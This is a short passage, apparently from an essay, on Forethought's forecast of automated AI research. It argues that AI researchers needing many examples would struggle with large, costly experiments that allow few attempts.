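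AI research matters most for Forethought's forecast. Patel describes the companies' plan as automating AI research first and leaving the automated researchers to solve data efficiency. They could practise on small experiments, which take little time or computation and are easy to score. But an experiment at the largest scale can take months and an enormous amount of computation, so researchers get few attempts and have to learn a lot from each one. An AI researcher that needs thousands of examples would be weakest at these large experiments, and the gains Forethought hopes for may depend on them.
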